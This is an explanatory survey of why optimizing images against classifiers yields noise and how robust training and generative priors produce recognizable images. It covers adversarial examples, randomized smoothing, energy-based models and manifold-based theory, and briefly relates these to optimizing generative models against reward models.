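# Perceptually aligned gradients and generative priors in optimization against classifiers

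## Why optimizing an image against a classifier usually gives noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "box turtle" or "paper towel". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with coefficients, called weights, that are learned from labelled photographs. They are very accurate on pictures like those in training. A classifier can also be used to produce an image, by choosing a category and adjusting the pixels until that category's score is as high as possible. With an ordinary classifier, the result is usually grain or static, which the classifier assigns to the category with near certainty. Researchers know several ways to get a recognizable picture from this procedure, but they disagree about why those ways work. The disagreement also matters for generative models, because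 developers train them by optimizing against a learned score too.

### Scores, gradients and pixel search

An image classifier commonly takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so its input is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into one raw score per category, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A high probability therefore means that one category scored well above the others, and nothing in the calculation measures whether the input looks like a photograph.

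Training uses the gradient, which gives how fast an output changes when each adjustable quantity changes slightly. During training, the images stay fixed and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces errors. The gradient can also be used to change an image while the weights stay fixed. The gradient of one category's score with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each red, green or blue value in the image, and each number shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the score. Repeatedly adjusting the values in this way is gradient ascent, which is called pixel search when the variables are pixels. The classifier is then being used as a scorer, meaning any model whose output someone is maximizing.

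Fleuret's lecture *Optimizing inputs*, from a course on deep learning, shows how to optimize an image against a classifier in a few lines of code. The code starts with an image of faint random noise. It then runs the classifier, computes the gradient of the chosen category's score with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel a small step along that gradient, repeating this 250 times. The code also subtracts a penalty for fine detail from the score. Without the penalty, the images fill with rapid pixel-to-pixel variation, as in the lecture's two examples, which maximize the scores for "bathtub" and "lipstick".

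Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran pixel search on AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and stopped when the classifier's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

Later scorers have the same weakness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) optimized images starting from pure noise, clipping the pixels to the range 0 to 1 after each step and stopping once the probability of the target category passed 0.9. They also tried CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Real images score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Optimizing the pixels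 raised the score to 0.6, and worked just as well when the caption was a string of random letters, which no picture could depict. Inputs that a scorer rates very highly but a person would not are called adversarial optima.

### Adversarial examples

The better-known form of the problem starts from a real photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label. They called the changed images adversarial examples. They got AlexNet to label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Many of the examples they made from handwritten digits also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely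 different data, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

Random changes do far less damage, because the network is unstable along the directions given by the gradient but stable in almost all others. On the digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. In a similar check by Fleuret on photographs, none of 1,000 random images at twice the adversarial image's distance from the original changed the label.

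The same gradient produces both adversarial examples, which look like photographs with the wrong label, and images optimized from noise, which look like static. The two searches differ in where they start and how far they may change the image. An adversarial example still looks like the original photograph because the search limits how much the photograph can change. A search from noise has no photograph to preserve, so the result shows only what the gradient added.

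An intermediate case makes this easier to see. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, started from photographs but allowed a change of 40 units of straight-line distance in pixel space. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) puts the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130, so 40 units is plenty of room to paint in parts of another object. Against an ordinary network the search used the room to make the original photograph grainy. (Against networks trained to resist adversarial changes, it painted in features of the target class.)

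### A linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that none of this requires a complicated network. Take the simplest possible scorer, a weighted sum of the pixels:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 150,528.

Let m be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Now change every pixel by the same small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each pixel adds ε times the size of its weight, every contribution is positive, and the score rises by

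ε × m × n.

With ε = 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the change to the image is invisible, but the rise is 150,528 / 255 × m, or about 590m.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down. The contributions then mostly cancel, and the size of their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. If the weights are all about the same size, the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 1.5m. Both changes alter each pixel by the same amount, but the earlier one moves the score nearly 400 times as far as the random one.

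Whether 590m is a large change depends on how much scores vary between images. As a rough comparison, if pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores would have a standard deviation of about 97m, so the invisible change would shift the score by about six standard deviations. Pixel values in real images are correlated, which changes this figure but not the mechanism.

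The same calculation applies to the search from noise. Suppose the search starts instead from uniform grey, with every pixel at 0.5, and runs until it reaches the limits of the pixel range. Each pixel ends at 1 or 0 according to the sign of its weight, and the score rises by 0.5 × m × n, about 75,000m. The image has moved in the same direction as in the invisible change, but 127 times as far. The finished image shows the pattern of signs in w, so a person can recognize something in it only if that pattern looks like something. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed this pattern for a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The pattern was not readily recognizable as related to 3s or 7s, yet adding it at a quarter of the pixel range raised the error to 99%.

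Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy. They tested this by taking one step that moved each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. On an ImageNet network, ε = 0.007 was enough to change a photograph's label. They also started from random noise on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten categories. A single gradient step produced the desired category 75% of the time on average, ranging from about a quarter of the time for airplanes to every time for frogs and trucks. Even without a gradient step, the network gave 93% of pure noise images a probability above one half for some category.

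### Why such directions exist

The linear example shows how small changes add up. It leaves open why training produces weights whose pattern means nothing to a person.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the pattern is meaningful, though not to people. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and so helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using such features because it rewards only accuracy.

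In their main experiment, they took the CIFAR-10 training images, chose a new class at random for each, added a small adversarial change that made a network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Because the adversarial changes might have added traces of visible features, they also ran a version in which the new class was always a fixed shift of the old one, so that anything visible in the images pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network trained on that version still got 43.7% right. The adversarial changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

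That does not make every adversarial change informative. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that if the features behind these changes were as useful as natural ones, a network trained on them alone should also learn good general-purpose representations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested whether adversarial examples also shifted the output of four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points. A change that exploits a quirk of one network's weights should not affect all the copies, unlike a change to a predictive feature they share. About 40% of the successful examples barely changed the other copies' output when each pixel could change by at most 3/255, but only 0.2% did at a limit of 8/255. Very small changes seem to rely more on quirks, and larger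 ones on shared features. A search from noise has no such limit, so this evidence suggests it would rely mostly on shared features, although Crawford and colleagues started only from real images.

Another explanation rests on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A classifier learns to separate categories and doesn't need to learn what their members look like. Fleuret illustrates this with height. Someone three metres tall would be even more likely to be a man than someone two metres tall, though no man is three metres tall. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the region a classifier assigns to a category can be far larger than the part its training images occupy, and that confidence can be very high deep inside the region, where there are no photographs. Salvatore and colleagues have since measured these regions and found that they extend in nearly every dimension. This is hard to detect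 from ordinary accuracy. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it. The network made no errors in 10 million samples, even though most of the axes of its learned boundary were in the wrong place.

A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to interference between features inside the network. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then have to share directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many together so that it adds up, as small pixel changes do in the linear example. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in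 Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks in which they could control how much the features overlapped. When every class had room for its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks succeeded once classes had to share directions, and they closely followed the direction the theory predicted.

The case for superposition is weaker in realistic networks. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions near the end of an image classifier, interference between the classes predicted the structure of attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect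 that it may be the primary cause, but concede that no one can yet test this by adjusting superposition directly in a real network.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they differ on whether the noise is class information that people cannot see, the result of leaving a score unconstrained far from the data, or a side effect of compression.

### From pixels to generative models

In all three accounts, the defect is in the classifier. Ordinary photographs rarely expose it, but a search over pixels can reach the vast number of images that no camera would take. One could therefore leave the classifier alone and restrict the search. The most powerful restriction available is a generator, a model trained to turn random numbers into realistic images or other data. The generator's input vector, called the latent, determines its output. Gradient ascent on the latent, with the generator's weights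 fixed, still maximizes the classifier's score but can only reach images the generator can make.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues hoped that generative models would help, because a model that also estimated how probable an image was could lower its confidence on improbable ones. The generative models of the time were too weak to test this on ImageNet. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a classifier built on a generative model still misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples, so modeling the data does not automatically protect a classifier.

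Developers now also optimize generative models themselves. They train a reward model to score outputs using human judgments, such as which of two answers people prefer. In policy training, they then change a generative model's weights so that its outputs score higher. Pixel search changes a single image, but in policy training a defect in the reward model can affect everything the trained model goes on to produce. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* states the general worry that a function can correctly judge whether an action looks good on virtually all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

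How far the worry applies depends on what causes the noise. The cause may be the scorer, whose gradient favours patterns that no person would count as evidence, or a search that is free to leave natural images, or the noise may require both. If a trained generator with fixed weights can keep the search among natural images, does any of that protection remain when the optimization changes the weights?

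## The view that the classifier is at fault: evidence from robust training

If the noise comes from a defect in the classifier, repairing the classifier should remove it, even when the search stays the same. Researchers have tested this since 2018 by running the same pixel search on networks of the same design that differ only in their training. The ordinary network produces noise, while the repaired one usually produces something a person can recognize. Researchers most often repair the network with adversarial training, a defence against attackers that has no stated aim of producing pictures.

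### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a loss small on labelled photographs. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead looked for weights that keep the loss small after the most damaging permitted change to each photograph:

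min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most ε = 8/255 to each pixel value. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack.

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient ascent:

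1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the photograph x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often seven or ten times.

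In symbols, each round computes x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π stands for step 4. The outer step then updates the weights as usual, using the altered image with its correct label. The attack must restart for every batch because the weights have changed, so with seven rounds, training takes roughly eight times as much computation. Many of the experiments below limit the straight-line length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. In those experiments, step 3 follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and step 4 shrinks the total change to the permitted length.

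Gradient ascent might miss a change to the image that raises the loss more than the one it finds. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

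In the linear example from the previous section, the worst permitted change lowers the score for the right answer by ε × m × n, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from the score. Each weight adds to this reduction in proportion to its size. An attacker can shift each class by ε towards the other, so a weight on a pixel has a net benefit only if the two classes differ there by more than about 2ε on average. Training pushes the weights on pixels with smaller differences towards zero. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw this when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Unlike the robust classifier, the ordinary one put weight even on pixels that were only weakly related to the label.

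Many weak features together can predict a label well, so ignoring them can reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial task. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the others, say 10,000 of them, leans towards the label by only 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 reverses the lean and brings accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. On this task, no classifier can achieve both 99% accuracy without the attack and 95% accuracy under it, however much data it learns from.

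### Making pictures with one robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as an image. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible features of the photograph, even though the only processing was to clip and rescale the values. When they changed images along these gradients much further than the limit used in training, the images often looked like members of another class. They attribute these results to the set S of changes allowed in training, which carries information about human vision because designers fill it with changes that people ignore. On their account, a network that is also insensitive to those changes has to rely on features closer to the ones people use.

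In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) turned this into a method for making images. They trained a standard ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier against changes of up to 3 units of Euclidean distance. To make an image of a chosen class, they took 60 gradient steps of length 1 from a starting image to raise the probability of that class, keeping the result within 40 units of the start. They used no penalty for grain and no generator. The images were varied and recognizable, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate.

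"Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier" compares images generated using a robust classifier with those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. One measure was the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading GAN, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22 and an older GAN's 8.4.

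The Inception Score on ImageNet is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is computed from a classifier's predictions. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks, so the scoring network is likely to classify them confidently. Their images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images in a network's internal features, and lower is better.

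The starting images also matter. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues shrank the training photographs to a quarter of their width and height, computed the average and covariances of the pixel values, and drew random starting images from a normal distribution with those statistics. These images already have the class's typical colours and rough arrangement of light and dark, so they act as a prior, meaning anything that favours natural-looking outputs during a search. The search could move at most 40 units from its starting image, less than a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, so it preserved much of this structure. The method therefore combined a robustly trained classifier with a modest prior.

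That help cannot explain the whole result. In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues started from photographs of one kind of animal and searched for images of another, staying within 300 units of the starting photograph. This is a loose limit, since no two images can be more than 388 units apart. The results still resembled the target class. The researchers also turned rough animal sketches, drawn by a student with no art training, into realistic-looking pictures.

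The same classifier could edit images. Filling a gap meant raising the score of the correct class while penalizing changes outside the missing square. Many fills resembled the original, some differed from it but were plausible, and others were plainly wrong. When used to enlarge small pictures, the classifier gave sharper results than bicubic interpolation, a standard method, but hardly more accurate ones. It scored 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, on a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better.

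Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on cues too faint for people to notice, but the network can still learn irrelevant cues that are easy to see. One classifier, adversarially trained to tell horses from zebras with a limit on the change to each pixel, came to associate horses with blue sky. Maximizing its "horse" score then did not turn zebras into horses in the expected way. Nothing in the training objective marks a blue sky as irrelevant to whether an animal is a horse.

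### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training uses gradients to find its attacks, so readable gradients could be a by-product of that particular procedure. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by a different route. It takes a network f and replaces its output with an average over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + η), with each value of η drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

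A small change to x barely alters the set of noisy copies, so it cannot alter the average much. This gives a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training lacks. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, then no change shorter than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter its answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64 units. The noise itself is far larger. In 150,528 dimensions its typical length is 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194 units, more than the distance between two ordinary photographs. In practice a program estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

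Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 whose only special training was on photographs with random noise added. At each step of the search, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. An ordinary network's images were grainy, but the smoothed network's images took on visible features of the target class, starting from the same photographs and with the same limit of 40 units. More noise gave more coherent images. At σ = 1 the search tended to produce a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the image.

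This makes it unlikely that readable gradients are peculiar to adversarial training. However, the evidence consists of pictures that readers judge by eye, and many of them lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes. When Kaur and colleagues generated images from scratch, they also drew the starting points from a normal distribution fitted to each class.

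Smoothing also makes it harder to distinguish repairing the scorer from changing the search. Adding fresh noise to the image before computing each gradient is mathematically equivalent to searching on the smoothed scorer. Kaur and colleagues found that even one noisy copy per step produced images only slightly less developed than 20 copies did. Someone who blames the search could therefore describe the same program as an ordinary search made less sensitive to exact pixel values. That description fits adversarial training less well, because adversarial training changes the network's weights and leaves the search program the same.

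### Tests on people

The experiments so far relied on a classifier's score or the researchers' own judgment. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked other people what they saw. They used four ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially against changes of up to 1, 3 or 10 units of straight-line distance. With each network, they altered photographs by up to 30 units to move the network's answer either away from the correct category or to a chosen one. Participants recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second, then picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

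A change of 30 units is small. It is less than a quarter of the typical distance between ImageNet images, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people's answers stay stable under random changes of that size. Changes of the same size made with the ordinary network also had almost no effect on people's answers. But when the changes were made with the network trained at 3 units, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When those changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real image of the target category, up to the same limit, did not change their answers.

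This is the best evidence that the fault lies in the classifier. The network's design, the search and the starting photographs were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the training. People judged the results, which avoids the circularity of the Inception Score. The attack's changes were also ten times larger than those used in training, so the repair had an effect well beyond the region where training directly enforced it.

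Gaziv and colleagues also started searches from uniform noise, which contains no information about the target class. People then chose the target category 70% of the time, more often than when the search started from photographs. But a forced choice among nine animals is an easy test, since a vague suggestion of a shell may be enough to make "turtle" the best answer. Gaziv and colleagues also report that for some categories the images made from noise were often unconvincing. A search can therefore produce a recognizable hint of the class without class information in the starting image, but that information seems to help a great deal with producing a good picture.

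The amount of robustness matters too. Compared with training at 3 units, training at 1 unit gave changes that affected people much less, and training at 10 units gave changes that were somewhat less effective for their size. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) likewise found readable gradients only at intermediate levels of robustness.

Robust networks also differ from people in some respects. Changes had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) examined one-sided mistakes, in which one category is mistaken for another more often than the reverse. In people, these imbalances are weak and spread widely across categories. Adversarial training weakened them in networks but left them narrowly concentrated, so a summary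 score put the networks in the human range although their pattern of mistakes differed.

### Robust classifiers as image generators now

Robust accuracy has improved since 2017 but is still well below ordinary accuracy. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classifies 90.39% of normal test images and 66.30% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. An ordinary network of the same design scores 96.10% and 0%. On 100 ImageNet classes at the low resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, their method reached 63.02% and 32.40%.

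Their network is also an image generator, of a kind that goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Because the softmax depends only on the differences between a classifier's raw scores, ordinary training leaves their overall level free. Grathwohl and colleagues used that level to represent how plausible the image is:

p(x) is proportional to the sum over all classes y of exp(f(x)[y]),

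where f(x)[y] is the raw score of class y. The negative logarithm of this sum is the image's energy, so plausible images have low energy. In such a joint energy-based model, training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images that the model's own gradient search produces. The search acquires a reason to prefer natural images, and that reason sits inside the scorer.

The comparison by Jiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 makes it possible to see how far robustness and image quality go together:

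| Network | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original joint energy-based model | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| Best earlier joint model for image quality | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| WEAT, a robust classifier, with its own starting images | 83.36% | 49.02% | 30.74 |
| WEAT, with the starting images used for comparison | 83.36% | 49.02% | 177.92 |
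| Jiang and colleagues' joint model | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

Image quality and robustness are not closely related. The model with the best images is much less robust than the one by Jiang and colleagues, and the original joint model makes passable images but has almost no robustness under strong attack. WEAT's results depend heavily on where the search begins. Its starting images came from principal component analysis, a way of summarizing how a set of images varies, and without them its FID was nearly six times as high.

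A further test by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With adversarial training alone, their network reached 62.96% accuracy under attack and an FID of 173.53. Adding a term that trains the network to give attacked images the same energy as the originals raised accuracy under attack by less than two percentage points but lowered the FID to 42.57. The run with adversarial training alone broke down partway through, which may exaggerate the contrast, but its FID is close to WEAT's.

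A likely reason is that adversarial training corrects the classifier only near photographs, while a search that generates a whole image passes through regions far from any photograph. On this reading, the classifier is still at fault, but making it robust to small changes is only part of the repair, because it also has to be accurate wherever the search goes.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part training method built around that requirement. The first part is ordinary adversarial training for classification. The second part takes images from outside the training set and changes their pixels by following the gradient that lowers their energy, with no limit on how far the images may move. It then trains the network to tell the results from real photographs. Each round corrects the network's scores for the images this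 search has just reached, and the next round searches using the corrected network. After training, the same search generates images, without the correction step.

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Yin and colleagues' largest model matched VAR-d16, a small version of a 2024 generator, and beat two 2021 diffusion models, ADM-G and LDM-4-G, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Pixel search on a classifier can therefore compete with purpose-built generators from a few years ago. Training works best when it starts from outside images, but it also works from pure random noise. In theory, the fully trained model gives all real images the same energy, so it separates natural images from others but doesn't measure how common each kind is.

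However, good generation does not require adversarial robustness. *EGC Image Generation and Classification via a Diffusion Energy Based Model* (2023) describes a joint model with 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an FID of 6.05. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Yin and colleagues, notes that EGC lacks adversarial robustness. EGC learned from images at many noise levels, which is another way to make a network's gradients reliable far from clean photographs.

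Robust networks can also help when the scorer itself can't be changed. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) searched a generator's latent space for visible changes to an image that would alter an ordinary classifier's answer. They measured distances between images by the internal features of a robust network. Earlier methods that used pixels or an ordinary network's features to measure distance often changed the classifier's answer without meaningfully changing the image's content. Using robust features led to changes that a person could recognize, though this may be partly because the search started with a path from the original to a real image of the target class.

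## Why robust classifiers have readable gradients

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes of every kind, whether or not a person would notice them, yet it changes how the gradient looks as well as shrinking it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju offer an explanation. A classifier has to stay sensitive to the changes that turn one natural image into another, because otherwise it could not tell the classes apart, but it can lose its sensitivity to all other changes without becoming less accurate. On this account, robust training mostly removes the noisy part of the gradient, and what remains points along changes that a person can recognize.

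### On-manifold and off-manifold changes

The explanation assumes that natural images lie on a manifold, a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. Near any image x, this surface is almost flat, and the flat space that touches it at x is called the tangent space. The tangent space contains the small changes that keep the image natural, such as a slight turn of an animal's head. These changes are called on-manifold, while changes at right angles to the tangent space, such as added grain, are called off-manifold.

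Let P be the matrix that projects any change u onto the tangent space at x. Then Pu is the on-manifold part of the change, and u_off = u − Pu is the off-manifold part. Let f be the classifier's output for one class and g its gradient at x. Relative off-manifold robustness compares how much f reacts to the off-manifold part of some random noise with how much it reacts to all of the noise:

ρ₁ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

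On-manifold gradient alignment depends on how much of the gradient's squared length lies outside the tangent space:

ρ₂ = |g − Pg|² / |g|².

A low ρ₁ means that the classifier largely ignores off-manifold noise, and a low ρ₂ means that its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two numbers become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For a small change u, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

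f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ g·u.

If the entries of u are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average of (g·u)² is σ²|g|², because the products of different entries average to zero. For the off-manifold part, g·u_off equals (g − Pg)·u, so the average of its square is σ²|g − Pg|². Dividing one average by the other cancels σ²:

ρ₁ ≈ σ²|g − Pg|² / (σ²|g|²) = ρ₂.

Robust training could make a noisy gradient readable by shrinking its off-manifold part, without ever steering it towards natural images. On CIFAR-10, for example, Srinivas and colleagues estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have only about 4% of its squared length in that tangent space, so ρ₂ would be 0.96. If training then cut the off-manifold part to a tenth of its length and left the on-manifold part alone, the ratio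 of off-manifold to on-manifold squared length would fall from 23 to 0.23, and ρ₂ would fall to about 0.19.

The theorem holds for any smooth function, so it doesn't show that robust classifiers have either property. It is also exact only for vanishingly small noise. Extending it to larger noise would require assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves.

### What an ideal classifier's gradient contains

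A gradient can lie along the manifold and still have nothing to do with the class. For example, changing the weather behind a dog gives another natural image of a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a binary mask to split each image's pixel values into a signal and a distractor. The distractor must be statistically independent of the class, and the signal contains as few values as this condition allows. If people photograph cats and dogs in the same variety of places, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

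They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows exactly how probable each image is within each class. When all classes are equally common, its probability for class i is

p(i|x) = p(x|i) / Σⱼ p(x|j),

and the gradient of the logarithm of this probability is

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

Each vector ∇log p(x|j) points towards images that are more typical of class j. If all these vectors lie in the tangent space, any weighted sum of them does too, so the classifier's gradient is on-manifold. Because the background is independent of the class, every ∇log p(x|j) has the same entries there, which we can call d. The weights p(j|x) sum to one, so the gradient's background entries are d − d = 0, and the gradient lies entirely on the signal part of the image.

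This result depends on some idealization. The probabilities p(x|j) have no usable gradient if images lie exactly on a thin surface, so Srinivas and colleagues add slight noise to the data, which gives every point in pixel space some probability. They also take the class gradients to lie in the tangent space by definition.

Images can't always be split into signal and distractor. Handwritten digits on a black background have no distractor. In a dataset with many varied classes, the surroundings usually give information about the class, so almost everything is signal. The blue sky that one robust classifier associated with horses also counts as signal if it appears more often behind horses than behind zebras. The theorem then shows only that the ideal gradient follows natural changes, and a person might still not see the object in it.

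### From the ideal classifier to trained networks

Srinivas and colleagues connect these theorems to real networks with two hypotheses. The first is that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it lies on the signal part of the image. The second is that robust training makes networks insensitive to changes away from that part. They prove neither, but they give reasons to expect the second.

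One common way to make a network robust is to add a penalty λ|g|² to the training loss. Since the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are at right angles, the penalty splits in two:

λ|g|² = λ|Pg|² + λ|g − Pg|².

Training should shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient first, because this doesn't hurt performance on natural images, whereas shrinking the on-manifold part makes the classes harder to separate. The argument is rigorous for linear classifiers. With a squared-error loss and a penalty on the size of the weights, the best weights are a weighted sum of the training images. If all those images lie in a linear subspace, the weights do too, and the classifier ignores any change perpendicular to it.

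Srinivas and colleagues trained deep ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, randomized smoothing and the gradient penalty, each at many strengths. They estimated tangent spaces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed under random on-manifold and off-manifold changes of the same length.

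They also needed a numerical measure of how readable a gradient is. The Bayes-optimal classifier isn't available for real photographs, so they used a diffusion model as a stand-in. Its denoiser D takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one, and the vector

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

estimates the direction in which the image becomes more probable. They compared this vector with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of similarity based on AlexNet's internal features that agrees well with human judgments.

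With little or no robust training, the networks were accurate but reacted more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and their gradients looked like noise. Srinivas and colleagues call this weak robustness. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell steadily while sensitivity to on-manifold changes stayed nearly constant. The gradients were most similar to the diffusion model's in this middle range, which they call Bayes-aligned robustness. With still stronger training, which led to what they call excessive robustness, the networks also stopped reacting to on-manifold changes, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less readable again.

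The sequence was the same across training methods, and it fits the prediction that on-manifold sensitivity falls only if accuracy falls too. It may also explain why, in the tests on people described earlier, a network trained against changes of 10 units influenced people less than one trained against changes of 3 units.

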